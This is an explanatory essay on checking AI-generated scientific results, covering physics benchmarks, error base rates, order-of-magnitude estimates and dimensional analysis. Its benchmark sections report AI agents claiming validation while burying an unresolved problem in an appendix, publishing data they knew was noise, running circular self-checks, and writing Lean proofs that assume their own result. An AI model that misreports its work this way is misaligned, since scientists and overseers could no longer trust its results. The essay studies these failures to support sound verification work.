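# Checking AI-produced scientific results: the skills it takes and which of them fade

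## What checking a machine-made result involves

Checking a scientific result means deciding whether to believe it without doing all of the work again. Scientists routinely do this with their own and other people's results. They ask whether a number is a sensible size, whether the units agree, whether a new formula matches a familiar one in a simple case, and whether a graph looks like something an instrument could have produced. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce derivations, data analyses and whole manuscripts, so scientists have to apply the same checks to results that no person has worked through.

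Much of this output is help with routine research tasks. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists used general-purpose models for analysis, coding and manuscript preparation, and reported saving nearly seven hours a week. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of so-called AI scientists, describes programs that carry out a whole study in one loop, in which they propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment, analyse the outcome and draft the paper. Researchers call a model that runs in such a loop, with tools to search and compute, an agent.

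The volume of results to check is also new. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) quotes the repository's own statement that about 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a topic, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, and they found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. Journals and referees assume that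 an author has already checked a paper and answers for it, but nobody had done that here.

Good prose is now even weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be, because a model's wrong derivation can read as smoothly as a right one. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which rewards whatever looks correct to the raters, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

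### Checking and redoing

Redoing a calculation gives a second answer to compare with the first, but takes about as much work. A sanity check takes much less, because it is a quick test that a correct result must pass and many wrong ones fail. For example, solving an equation may take weeks, while substituting the solution back in takes minutes. Eigner and colleagues recommend using this difference in effort wherever it exists. An untrusted program can search for a proof or a solution, and a small trusted program can then verify it. A mistake in the search may make the check fail, but it cannot make a false statement pass.

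Much research has no such shortcut. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on fundamental physics, argues that verifying an agent's workflow becomes as hard as writing it by hand once the analysis is complex enough. Some steps also cannot be undone. Physicists often hide the decisive data from themselves until they have settled on their method, and they can lose months of work if an error surfaces after they look.

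Even a perfect tool checks only what someone gives it. Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the author's claim, what actually runs (such as a script, a simulation or a formal theorem), and the tool's verdict. A sound tool gives a reliable verdict on what ran, but doesn't establish that what ran matches the claim. They cite a Lean version of a proof about fluid flow that had m + 5 derivatives in an estimate where m + 4 belonged. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the statement it proved was slightly different from the intended one.

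### Closed answers and open-ended research

How much a checker has to contribute depends heavily on the kind of result, as two evaluations from autumn 2026 show. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Each calculation applies known techniques to a new case and has an answer that nobody could guess or look up. A world expert would typically need a day or less to complete one. The organisers converted symbolic answers into numbers, so marking only required comparing values.

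OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of under three dollars each. The problem it missed was to find an equation that would generate a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. Without web access, Astra solved 46.

The organisers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the specialists who had contributed those problems, the errors turned out to be in the specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists had corrected their solutions, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right.

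Weaker models made more familiar kinds of mistakes. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 applied formulas from a published paper to a black-hole problem. The formulas needed changing because the paper treats a five-dimensional spacetime and the problem had four dimensions. Without web access, both models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash computed the lengths of curves where the problem called for the areas of surfaces. Chandra and colleagues say an expert would find mistakes like these obvious. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes. In one case it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the question specified, which a reader checking only for obvious mistakes would have missed.

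*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on work closer to a research job. Forty-two physicists turned their own projects, each with at least two weeks of work behind it, into 56 tasks. The agent receives a brief like one a professor might give a new group member, with data or a simulated instrument where needed, and must return both numbers and a manuscript. A script compares the numbers with withheld reference values. A second AI agent then grades the manuscript and the working against criteria the physicist wrote, and an attempt that fails any essential criterion fails overall.

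Each agent tried every task three times, for a total of 168 attempts per agent. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 (27.4%). It got all the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, so in about 30 attempts the numbers were right but the research still wasn't good enough to pass.

The physicists reviewed the records of all 168 GPT-6 Astra attempts by hand. Of the 143 marked as failures, they tagged 48% for weak rigour, 34% for poor physical intuition, 27% for problems with the literature and 26% for problems with following instructions. An attempt could receive several tags. Wrong physics was less common than any of these. Weak rigour covered methods that broke down on unusual inputs and circular self-verification, in which the agent's test rests on the same wrong assumption as its result. In a cosmology task, the agents built an analysis that returned a precise distance scale even from spectra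 that lacked the feature the scale depends on. In a polymer task, they kept an incorrect sign rule, tuned other parameters around it and claimed validation, but left the unresolved problem in the appendix.

At its highest effort setting, the same model passed 98% of one test and 23% of the other. Part of the gap comes from length. An attempt at *FrontierPhysics* must pass every numerical test and meet every essential criterion, and an agent that met each of twenty independent requirements 95% of the time would meet all twenty only 36% of the time. Judgement probably accounts for most of the gap. A closed calculation has a set question and a single answer. Chandra and colleagues note that such a calculation comes late in research, after someone has settled on a theory, asked a good question of it and turned the question into something calculable. In an open-ended project, the agent must decide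 which source of error matters, or whether a standard threshold suits the particular data set.

A third evaluation, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), supports that reading. It gave five models theoretical-physics problems in which some assumption of a published paper had changed, first closed-book and then with tools for algebra and literature search. Over 209 pairs of answers, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The two settings also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so the tools may not account for the whole change. A person checking a result can likewise use a computation to find a wrong coefficient, but has to notice for themselves that an argument is missing.

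### What a passed check is worth

The detection rate of a check is the share of wrong results that it exposes. Suppose, to take round numbers, that 20% of the results from some source are wrong, and that a check exposes 60% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. Out of 100 results, 20 are wrong. The check stops 12 of those and lets 8 through, together with all 80 correct results. The chance that a result is wrong after it has passed is therefore

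0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 9%.

One pass has cut the doubt by about half. In general, with p for the share of wrong results, d for the detection rate and f for the share of correct results that the check wrongly rejects,

chance of error after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A second check with the same detection rate lowers the 9% to about 4% if it misses different errors, but leaves it at 9% if it misses the same ones. A long list of tests that the agent has already run is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests. If the agent has checked its units and fixed the errors it found, the remaining errors are ones that a units check cannot detect, so a reader who repeats the check learns little.

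Catching 60% of errors would also be good for a human reader. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in a manuscript. If a reviewer has the same chance of spotting the one error that matters, approval lowers a 20% risk of that error only to between 14% and 16%.

False alarms, which are correct results that a check or a checker rejects, matter more as the machine improves because they make up a larger share of all alarms. For example, a check might flag 60% of wrong results and 10% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 results are wrong, it flags 120 wrong results and 80 correct ones, so 40% of its alarms are false. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 12 wrong results and 98 correct ones, so nearly 90% of its alarms are false.

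When a result fails a check, the error may be in the checker's own working. This has happened with physics benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine questions on which every attempt by one strong model had been marked wrong. On the three sets drawn from public sources, 148 of 152 such cases were due to a faulty grader, question or reference answer. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because its key had the equivalent √6P/18. In *FrontierPhysics*, nine of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts should also have passed.

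How long to keep checking depends partly on how the time spent compares with the trouble a missed error would cause. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, analyzes this tradeoff using search theory, the mathematics of looking for something that may not be there. In a simple version, an error is present with probability p, causes c minutes of later trouble if missed, and survives t minutes of checking with probability e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The expected loss in minutes, t + c·p·e^(−t/κ), is lowest at t = κ ln(cp/κ). With that much checking, the chance of a missed error is κ/c, which does not depend on p. A better AI model, with a lower p, therefore shortens the checking but does not change the rate of missed errors, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

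In the same model, someone who believes errors are m times rarer than they are stops checking too early. This shortens the check but causes a net loss of κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per result. With κ at 30 minutes, the net loss is about 9 minutes for m = 2 and about 72 for m = 5.

### Which checks expose which errors

A single detection rate is incomplete because most checks catch one kind of error well and miss another. A units check can't detect a missing factor of two, and an order-of-magnitude estimate, which gives a quantity to the nearest power of ten, will usually miss it too. Finding errors in data requires looking at the data. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet (2026)*, a report on four attempts at autonomous research, advises working from the raw numbers because models tend to mistake errors for signal and to be too optimistic about middling results.

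Invented steps are harder to see because the text around them may be sound. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an audit that rejected 19 of 44 machine-written proofs that Lean had accepted. The rejected proofs relied on a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, including this placeholder, but the list does not show shortcuts hidden in definitions.

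The table sorts errors by what is wrong with the result and sets against each the checks most likely to expose it.

| Error | Example | Checks that expose it | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size | A yield ten times too high, or an effect larger than any comparable one | Rough estimate made beforehand; comparison with known effect sizes | Errors of a factor of two or three |
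| Wrong units | Pounds entered as kilograms; a length added to a time | Comparing the dimensions of every term; tracing each conversion | Missing pure numbers such as 2 or π |
| Wrong structure | Five-dimensional formulas used in four dimensions (Chandra and colleagues) | Limiting cases, symmetries and conservation laws; independent recomputation | A wrong term that vanishes in every case tested |
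| Wrong data | Noise that the agents had recognised and published anyway (You and colleagues) | Plotting the raw data; testing whether the values could come from a real measurement; reading the code that selects and cleans them | Fabricated values with realistic scatter |
| Wrong apparatus | Device calibration left out (You and colleagues) | Knowledge of the instrument; calibration and control runs; a second kind of instrument | A false signal common to both instruments |
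| Invented step | A proof that assumes its own result (Gusev and Bernal Neira) | Reading the derivation or code line by line; listing a formal proof's assumptions; independent recomputation | A shortcut hidden in a definition |

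## Estimating the size of the answer before reading it

An error in the size of a result is often the easiest to catch, but only for a reader who knows roughly what size to expect. Scientists get that expectation from an order-of-magnitude estimate, also called a Fermi estimate after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The estimate is useful as a check only if it doesn't come from the result itself. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) say that evaluating any equation requires an expectation formed independently of it. The simplest way to keep the estimate independent is to make it before reading the result.

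### Making the estimate

Mahajan (2014), in *The Art of Insight in Science and Engineering*, teaches a procedure that a checker can use with one addition, the alarm in the last step:

1. Before looking at the result, write down a quick guess.
2. Split the quantity into factors that are easier to judge.
3. For each factor, find the lowest and the highest value that seem plausible.
4. Take the geometric mean of each pair, which is the square root of their product.
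5. Combine the factors to get the estimate.
6. Decide how large a gap between estimate and result will count as an alarm, and only then read the result.

Splitting an estimate into parts helps because people judge some quantities much better than others. Mahajan's quick guess for the volume of a dollar bill runs from 0.1 to 10 cubic centimetres, a hundredfold range, but his guess for its width runs only from 10 to 20 centimetres. The thickness is hard to judge directly, but a pack of 500 sheets of paper is about 5 centimetres thick, so one sheet is about 0.01 centimetres thick. Multiplying a width of 15 centimetres by a height of 6 and a thickness of 0.01 gives a volume of about 1 cubic centimetre.

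The geometric mean is the midpoint in terms of ratios. For bounds of 3 and 300 it is 30, which is ten times the lower bound and a tenth of the upper one. The ordinary average, about 150, is about 50 times the lower bound but half the upper one.

Mahajan's estimate of the heat of vaporisation of water, the energy needed to turn a kilogram of boiling water into steam, shows the whole procedure. Mahajan considers a litre of water, which weighs a kilogram, on an electric stove. The energy is the burner's power multiplied by the time the water takes to boil away. To bound that time, Mahajan tries a value and adjusts it until it feels wrong. One minute is far too short, and 3 minutes is about the least that seems possible. At the other end, 100 minutes is far too long, and 30 would be fairly surprising. The geometric mean of 3 and 30 is a little under 10 minutes, or about 600 seconds.

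For the power, Mahajan reasons that a clothes iron already uses about 1 kilowatt, so 3 kilowatts is plausible for a burner. A second route agrees, since an American stove runs on 220 volts and a large household current is about 15 amperes, which multiply to about 3 kilowatts. The estimate is then

3,000 W × 600 s / 1 kg ≈ 2 million joules per kilogram.

The true value is about 2.2 million.

### Setting the alarm

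The uncertainty of a product is easiest to follow in powers of ten. A factor of 2 is 0.30 powers of ten, because 10^0.30 ≈ 2. Suppose an estimate has five factors, each good to a factor of 2. If all five were off in the same direction, the product would be off by 2^5 = 32. Independent errors rarely line up like that, because some factors come out too high and others too low. Their sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which Mahajan compares to the steps of a random walk. For five factors this gives

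0.30 × √5 ≈ 0.67 powers of ten, and 10^0.67 ≈ 4.7.

The product is therefore accurate to within a factor of about 4.7, so a tenfold gap between this estimate and a result is worth investigating, but a twofold gap isn't.

Suppose the estimate's errors follow a bell curve in powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 0.67. A correct result would then differ from the estimate by more than a factor of 2 about two times in three, and by more than a factor of 10 about one time in seven. The table gives the chance of an alarm under the same assumption, for this estimate and for a sharper one.

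| Error in the result | Estimate good to a factor of 4.7, alarm at tenfold | Estimate good to a factor of 2, alarm at fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 5% |
| Factor of 2 | 18% | 16% |
| Factor of 3 | 23% | 34% |
| Factor of 10 | 50% | 91% |
| Factor of 100 | 93% | Over 99% |

With the rougher estimate, flagging results that are off by a factor of ten or more catches only half of tenfold errors, because the estimate's own error narrows the gap as often as it widens it. A more accurate estimate allows a lower threshold, which catches far more of these errors and raises fewer false alarms, so the threshold should depend on how accurate the estimate is. With practice, estimating to within a factor of three seems a reasonable goal. A University of Pennsylvania course on estimation accepts answers within that margin (Sibley 2024, *MEAM 5490*).

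In the water example, the bounds on the time are a factor of about 3.2 either side of the middle, or 0.5 powers of ten. If the power is good to a factor of 2, the two uncertainties combine to 0.58 powers of ten, a factor of about 3.8. A program that reported 2,200 joules per kilogram because it mislabelled kilojoules as joules would be off by a factor of about a thousand, enough to set off any sensible alarm. A subtler mistake, which Mahajan warns about, is to calculate the energy needed to bring the water to the boil instead of the energy needed to boil it away. Starting from 20 °C, bringing it to the boil takes about 0.33 million joules per kilogram, a sixth of the estimate. That error would set off an alarm set at a factor of five but not one set at a factor of ten.

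An estimate can also be right when its inputs are wrong. Loretan, Delaval and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of Size and Scale and Order-of-Magnitude Reasoning in Secondary Science*, retell a classic estimate of a molecule's size, in which a teaspoon of oil spreads over half an acre of water. They take the teaspoon as 1 cubic centimetre and the half acre as 500 square metres. Dividing the volume by the area gives a film 2 nanometres thick, which is about the length of an oil molecule. But a teaspoon holds about 5 cubic centimetres, and half an acre is about 2,000 square metres. Both inputs are too small by a similar factor, so the errors nearly cancel, and the corrected figures give 2.5 nanometres.

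### The black plastic kitchenware error

In October 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods, by researchers at the campaign group Toxic-Free Future and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They screened 203 products and analysed the 20 that seemed most likely to contain the chemicals. National Geographic's *Here's why everybody is currently avoiding black plastic kitchen utensils* reports that 17 of the 20 contained flame retardants.

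The researchers estimated that a person cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reference dose, a daily amount unlikely to cause harm, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. They gave the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms, so the intake seemed to be 83% of the limit. But 7,000 times 60 is 420,000, so the intake was actually about 8% of the limit.

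Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, caught the error and explained it in a newspaper column, *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* A reader could have caught it without doing the multiplication, because the stated limit is only six times the dose per kilogram and so would suit an adult who weighed 6 kilograms. Everyone knows an adult's weight to within a factor of about two, so a discrepancy much smaller than tenfold could be enough to suggest an error here.

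The choice of unit made the error easier to miss. StatsChat's *Black spatulas* (2025) notes that the EPA document gives the dose as 0.007 milligrams, while the paper gave it as 7,000 nanograms. In milligrams, the limit for a 60-kilogram adult is 0.42, which has no string of zeros to miscount.

Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) corrected the limit in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*. They changed the original paper's statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose to "an order of magnitude lower", but maintained that the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusion. The error did not affect the finding that the products contained flame retardants, but it did undermine the suggestion that cooks were close to a safety limit, which had driven much of the public alarm.

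News coverage added a similar error. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported toxic chemicals in 85% of 203 items, which a reader would take to mean about 170 contaminated products, but the 85% was 17 out of 20.

Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) reported in a second correction, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, that the intake figure was also wrong because they had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study of hot cooking oil. The corrected intake was 7,900 nanograms a day, or about 2% of the limit. The original figure was too high by a factor of 4.4, which a check for tenfold errors would usually miss. Together, the two errors had made the exposure look 44 times larger relative to the limit than it was. Few readers know even roughly how much flame retardant a spatula releases in a frying pan, so finding the second error meant going back to the earlier study.

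### Why the estimate has to come first

Once people have seen a number, their own estimates drift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This can happen when they adjust the number only until it seems plausible. Mahajan places the average population density of the United States between 3 and 300 people per square mile. Someone who first saw the figure 1,000 and worked downwards might stop near 300, while someone who first saw 1 and worked upwards might stop near 3. Their answers would differ a hundredfold, though both would believe they had corrected the figure.

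Anchoring can also affect the values chosen for the factors. If an estimate multiplies five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, raising each one by a factor of 1.6 keeps it within its bounds but makes the product about ten times larger. A reader who already knows the answer can therefore reach it through choices that each look reasonable, even when it is ten times too large.

Language models also converge on numbers they have seen. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 529 Fermi questions to 15 small open-weight models. Copies of a model answered separately, then saw the answers of the other copies in their group and revised their own twice. In groups of five, the spread of answers fell by 93%, but the copies' shared error stayed the same. In a second set of runs, some copies revised without seeing any other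 answers. Their answers spread further apart, but their accuracy improved at least as much as that of copies that saw other answers, so seeing those answers had produced agreement without improving accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite earlier research that found the same in groups of people.

AI systems usually give the answer at once, so a checker who wants to estimate it first may have to ask for the working without the final number. A reader who has already seen the number can try a method that leaves little room to adjust the estimate to match, such as one based on known prices. Mahajan first estimated that an oil barrel holds about 60 gallons by picturing a roadside barrel, then estimated it again from prices. Oil cost about $100 a barrel and petrol about $2.50 a gallon before tax, so a barrel holds at least 40 gallons.

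### Reference values

Estimating an answer requires knowing some relevant sizes, and many people don't. Loretan and colleagues cite a study of first-year chemistry students who had just finished a general chemistry course. When asked how many carbon atoms would fit in a line across a printed dot, 75% chose 6 × 10²³, the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. A dot is about half a millimetre wide and atoms in a solid sit roughly 0.3 nanometres apart, so the answer is closer to two million.

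Linder (1999), in *Understanding estimation and its relation to engineering education*, found that mechanical engineering students also had considerable difficulty estimating common quantities such as force and energy. Shakerin (2005), in *Estimation and Its Importance in Engineering Education*, describes the questions, which covered the energy in a small battery, the drag on a cyclist and the power of a small motor. According to Kothiyal, Murthy and Chandrasekharan (2016) in *Hearts Pump and Hearts Beat*, practising engineers got the right order of magnitude in their own field and were off by a few orders outside it, while the students were off by several orders in both. Experience seems to help mainly in the field where it was gained, so a specialist checking an AI system's work in a neighbouring field should allow a larger gap between their estimate and the result before suspecting an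 error.

Translating an unfamiliar quantity into a familiar one can help. Mahajan would have no feel for whether seawater contains 200 millimoles of salt per litre, but can imagine how salty a cup of water tastes with half a teaspoon of salt in it, or with two teaspoons. The middle value, one teaspoon, gives about 4% salt by weight, and the oceans are actually about 3.5% salt.

A checker can also look up the factors without looking up the answer. Kothiyal and colleagues watched an experienced electrical engineer estimate the power of the human heart. She treated it as a pump, whose power is pressure times flow rate, looked up figures for both, and got 6 watts. At a typical resting flow of five litres a minute, the same formula gives about 1 watt. Her method was sound, but her estimate was five or six times too high even though she had looked up the inputs.

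Language models, at least the smaller ones, have been unreliable at making such estimates. The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested got the right order of magnitude on only 12% to 34% of questions. Their estimates were too high for quantities below about a million and too low for larger ones. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically cut the error by less than 2%, because all thirty tended to be wrong in the same way. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models of the time, including GPT-4o-mini, for ranges that were 99% certain to contain the answer, and about 65% of the ranges did. Neither study tested the strongest models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning, so today's best systems probably do much better.

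Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models' estimates got worse when the models listed the factors and a program multiplied them exactly. The share of answers wrong by more than a hundredfold rose from about 52% to 67%. This is also a warning for people, because splitting a quantity helps only if the estimator picks the right factors and knows them better than the whole. Otherwise a direct guess may be safer, which is a good reason to write one down at the start and compare it with the estimate built from factors.

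### When the estimate is wrong or too coarse

An alarm can also mean that the estimate left something out. In the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics to estimate that the Earth was between 10 and 100 million years old, as Loretan and colleagues recount. Geologists and supporters of Darwin's theory needed it to be far older. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so checking the geologists against Kelvin's figure would have raised a false alarm. The error came from his model of a cooling Earth, which omitted processes that mattered, and not from his arithmetic. Widening the bounds on the model's factors would not have revealed the omission.

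Many scientific claims also depend on differences far smaller than any warning threshold discussed here. If an AI system reports that a new catalyst raises a yield from 60% to 66%, an estimate can confirm that both yields are possible but can't help determine whether the catalyst works.

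## Checking units and dimensions

A reader who can't guess the size of a quantity can still check the formula for it by looking at its dimensions. A dimension is the kind of quantity something is, such as a length, a time or a mass, whatever unit it comes in. Metres and feet are different units with the same dimension. A correct formula obeys these rules:

- Terms that it adds, subtracts or compares have the same dimension.
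- The argument of an exponential, a logarithm or a sine is a pure number.
- Both sides have the same dimension.

The rule about arguments follows from the rule about adding. An exponential is the sum 1 + x + x²/2 + ..., and x and x² can have the same dimension only if x is a pure number. Logarithms can cause false alarms. A correct formula may contain ln p₂ − ln p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are pressures, because the difference equals ln(p₂/p₁) and that ratio is a pure number.

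### Waves on water

The frequency of waves on deep water depends on their length through the relation

ω² = gk + (σ/ρ)k³.

| Symbol | Quantity | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Angular frequency (2π times the waves passing per second) | 1/T |
| g | Acceleration due to gravity | L/T² |
| k | Wavenumber (2π divided by the wavelength) | 1/L |
| σ | Surface tension | M/T² |
| ρ | Density | M/L³ |

M, L and T stand for mass, length and time. The left side has dimension 1/T², and so does gk, because the lengths cancel. In the last term, σ/ρ has dimension L³/T², and multiplying by k³ leaves 1/T², so the formula passes the check.

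If an AI system had written k² for k³, the last term would have dimension L/T² and could not be added to gk. A reader would see the mistake without knowing anything about water. But the dimensions would still match if the system had written ½gk for gk, a minus sign for the plus, or the ordinary frequency for ω. The last of these mistakes would make the frequency wrong by a factor of 2π, or about 6.

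In water of depth h, the right side is multiplied by tanh(kh). Because tanh is built from exponentials, its argument must be a pure number, and kh is one. A unit check would therefore detect tanh(k) written by mistake, but it would not detect that the whole factor was missing, because the factor is itself a pure number.

### What dimensions can settle

The Buckingham pi theorem gives the exact limit of what dimensions can determine. Write down the powers of M, L and T for each quantity in a relation, one column per quantity. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent dimensions in it. The theorem states that the relation can be rewritten in terms of dimensionless groups, and that

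number of independent groups = number of quantities − rank.

The wave relation has five quantities and a rank of three, which leaves two groups. One choice is ω²/(gk) and σk²/(ρg). Dimensions therefore require only that

ω²/(gk) = F(σk²/(ρg)),

where F can be any function. The correct one is F(x) = 1 + x, but 1 − x and 1 + x² pass equally well. The choice 1 + x² gives ω² = gk + σ²k⁵/(ρ²g), which is wrong but obeys every rule.

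The theorem does rule out some formulas. Mass appears only in the dimensions of the surface tension σ and the density ρ, so the two must enter as a ratio. A formula for ω that contains ρ but not σ must therefore be wrong. Including the depth h gives six quantities and three dimensionless groups, and the new group is kh.

### The right dimension in the wrong unit

Two numbers can have the same dimension but different units. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) attributes the loss of the orbiter in September 1999 to such a mismatch. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to control its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. A program on the ground reported the size of each push in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software assumed newton-seconds, as the specification required. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the software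 underestimated the effect of the firings by that factor. The navigators had planned a closest approach to Mars of 226 kilometres. Later calculations put it at 57 kilometres, and the orbiter needed at least 80 to survive.

Checking dimensions would not have exposed the mistake, because both units are a force multiplied by a time. An alarm triggered only by a tenfold error would have missed it too. In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the files, the navigators noticed that the data looked wrong. But they could directly measure only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The spacecraft also calculated the pushes correctly itself and sent the results to Earth, but the navigation team learned this only long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing those results with the tracking data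 early on might have uncovered the problem.

When two figures that should agree differ by a constant ratio, a checker can compare the ratio with common conversion factors, such as 2.2 pounds to a kilogram, 57.3 degrees to a radian and 3.6 kilometres per hour to a metre per second.

### Units in code

Most programming languages store a quantity as a bare number, so a program can add a length to an area without any warning. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a tool that looks for such errors. Many robotics programs share libraries whose documentation gives units for the quantities they store. Ore and colleagues matched 246 of these quantities to their units by hand, and the tool follows the units through the arithmetic in each program. It found inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source systems, which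 together had over 900,000 lines of code. For a class of inconsistencies that the tool reported with high confidence, 87% of the reports were correct. The tool can't follow a quantity when it has no unit for it, so it may have missed many other inconsistencies.

A units check can catch errors that a numerical test misses. *Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"*, the page for another such tool, gives the example of a program that should calculate a distance as √(x² + y²) but uses y + y instead of y × y. The two are equal when y is 2, so a test with that value passes.

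According to *SA4U* (2022), unit errors make up over 10% of the bugs in the software that flies drones, and over 30% of these errors cause crashes.

Some programming languages can prevent many of these mistakes. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) describes a compiler (the program that prepares code to run) that tracks units. It accepts force minus mass times acceleration, but if velocity is used in place of acceleration, it rejects the code before it runs. Declaring the units takes extra typing, but an AI system that writes the code can do that too, so a reader loses little by asking for it.

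Language models still make mistakes with units when they supply numbers to other software. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) examined scripts that models had written for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. Several scripts contained generic values that the model should have worked out from the prompt. Timesteps and damping constants were occasionally wrong by orders of magnitude. LAMMPS reads these values as numbers without units, so a timestep of 1 means a femtosecond under one of its unit settings and a picosecond, a thousand times longer, under another.

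### When the units have disappeared

Physicists often choose natural units, in which the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ both equal 1. This shortens formulas but weakens the dimensional check. Lengths, times and masses all become powers of energy, so a checker can no longer tell a length from a time, or a mass from a frequency, by their dimensions.

A checker can restore the constants by multiplying the short formula by ħ^a c^b and choosing the powers that give the right dimension. For example, a particle of mass m has a characteristic length that physicists write as 1/m in natural units. The dimension of ħ is ML²/T and that of c is L/T. Cancelling the mass requires a = 1, and cancelling the time then requires b = −1. The power of length is 2a + b = 1, as it should be, so the full formula is ħ/(mc). For 1/m², the same steps give a = 2, b = −2 and an area, so that formula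 could not be a length.

The three dimensions give three conditions. Finding the unknown powers of the two constants takes two of them, which leaves one to test the formula. If the gravitational constant is also set to 1, there are three unknown powers, and some combination of them will make the dimensions of any formula match. The only way to recover the check is to go back to the step before the constants were set to 1. It is easier to ask the AI system to keep them in the derivation from the start.

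In a black-hole problem that Chandra and colleagues collected, three models computed lengths in place of areas. Checking units can't reveal this mistake, because the problem sets the temperature to 1/(2π). In natural units this also fixes the unit of length, so lengths and areas both become pure numbers.

The other problem is to calculate the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. It sets ħ and c to 1 but keeps energy as a dimension. The rate is proportional to the square of a coupling measured in inverse energy, so the rest of the formula must have units of energy cubed to give a rate in electronvolts. The problem gives the coupling per gigaelectronvolt and the other energies in electronvolts. Forgetting to convert would make the rate 10¹⁸ times too high.

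Cosmologists have a similar problem with h, a pure number of about 0.7 that represents the expansion rate of the universe and often appears in their units of distance. A stray factor of h³ changes a volume about threefold but leaves its dimension the same.

Normalising data also removes the units. Analysts often subtract a column's average and divide by its standard deviation, which turns heights and weights alike into pure numbers. A unit check then can't catch a program that adds them together. Analysts can restore the check by keeping the original averages and standard deviations and using them to convert the results back. Suppose weight rises by 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of height. If those standard deviations are 10 kilograms and 8 centimetres, the slope is 0.5 × 10/8, or about 0.6 kilograms per centimetre, which a reader can judge. Normalising also hides a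 column that is entirely in the wrong unit, because the normalised values come out the same and the mistake reappears only when the results are converted back.

### Systems that check dimensions automatically

Checking dimensions is little more than bookkeeping, so developers can build it into AI research systems. *ASTRA* (White, 2026) describes a program that analyses astronomical data and checks dimensions in every analysis. In one test, White replaced the names of all the measured quantities with x₁ to x₅, leaving only their units, and the program still built the same dimensionless group.

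White distinguishes three levels of physical validation and ranks dimensional consistency lowest, as "a necessary but weak check". Comparing a result with established findings is stronger, provided those findings apply to the data. The strongest check, in White's view, is deriving the expected value independently from the governing equations.

ASTRA's analysis of 24 filaments, long strands of gas in space, shows why the levels differ. The spread of gas speeds s, the mass per unit length m and the gravitational constant G form a single dimensionless group, s/√(Gm). If no other quantity matters, s must grow as the square root of m. Dimensions can't determine the value of the group at which the gas motion just balances gravity, which is 1/√2, or about 0.71. White deliberately stored the wrong value, √2, in the program's knowledge base. The measured value was 1.01, so the wrong figure would have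 made gravity appear stronger than the gas motion when it was weaker. Both figures are pure numbers, so checking dimensions could not reveal the error. ASTRA found it by solving the equations for a cylinder of gas.

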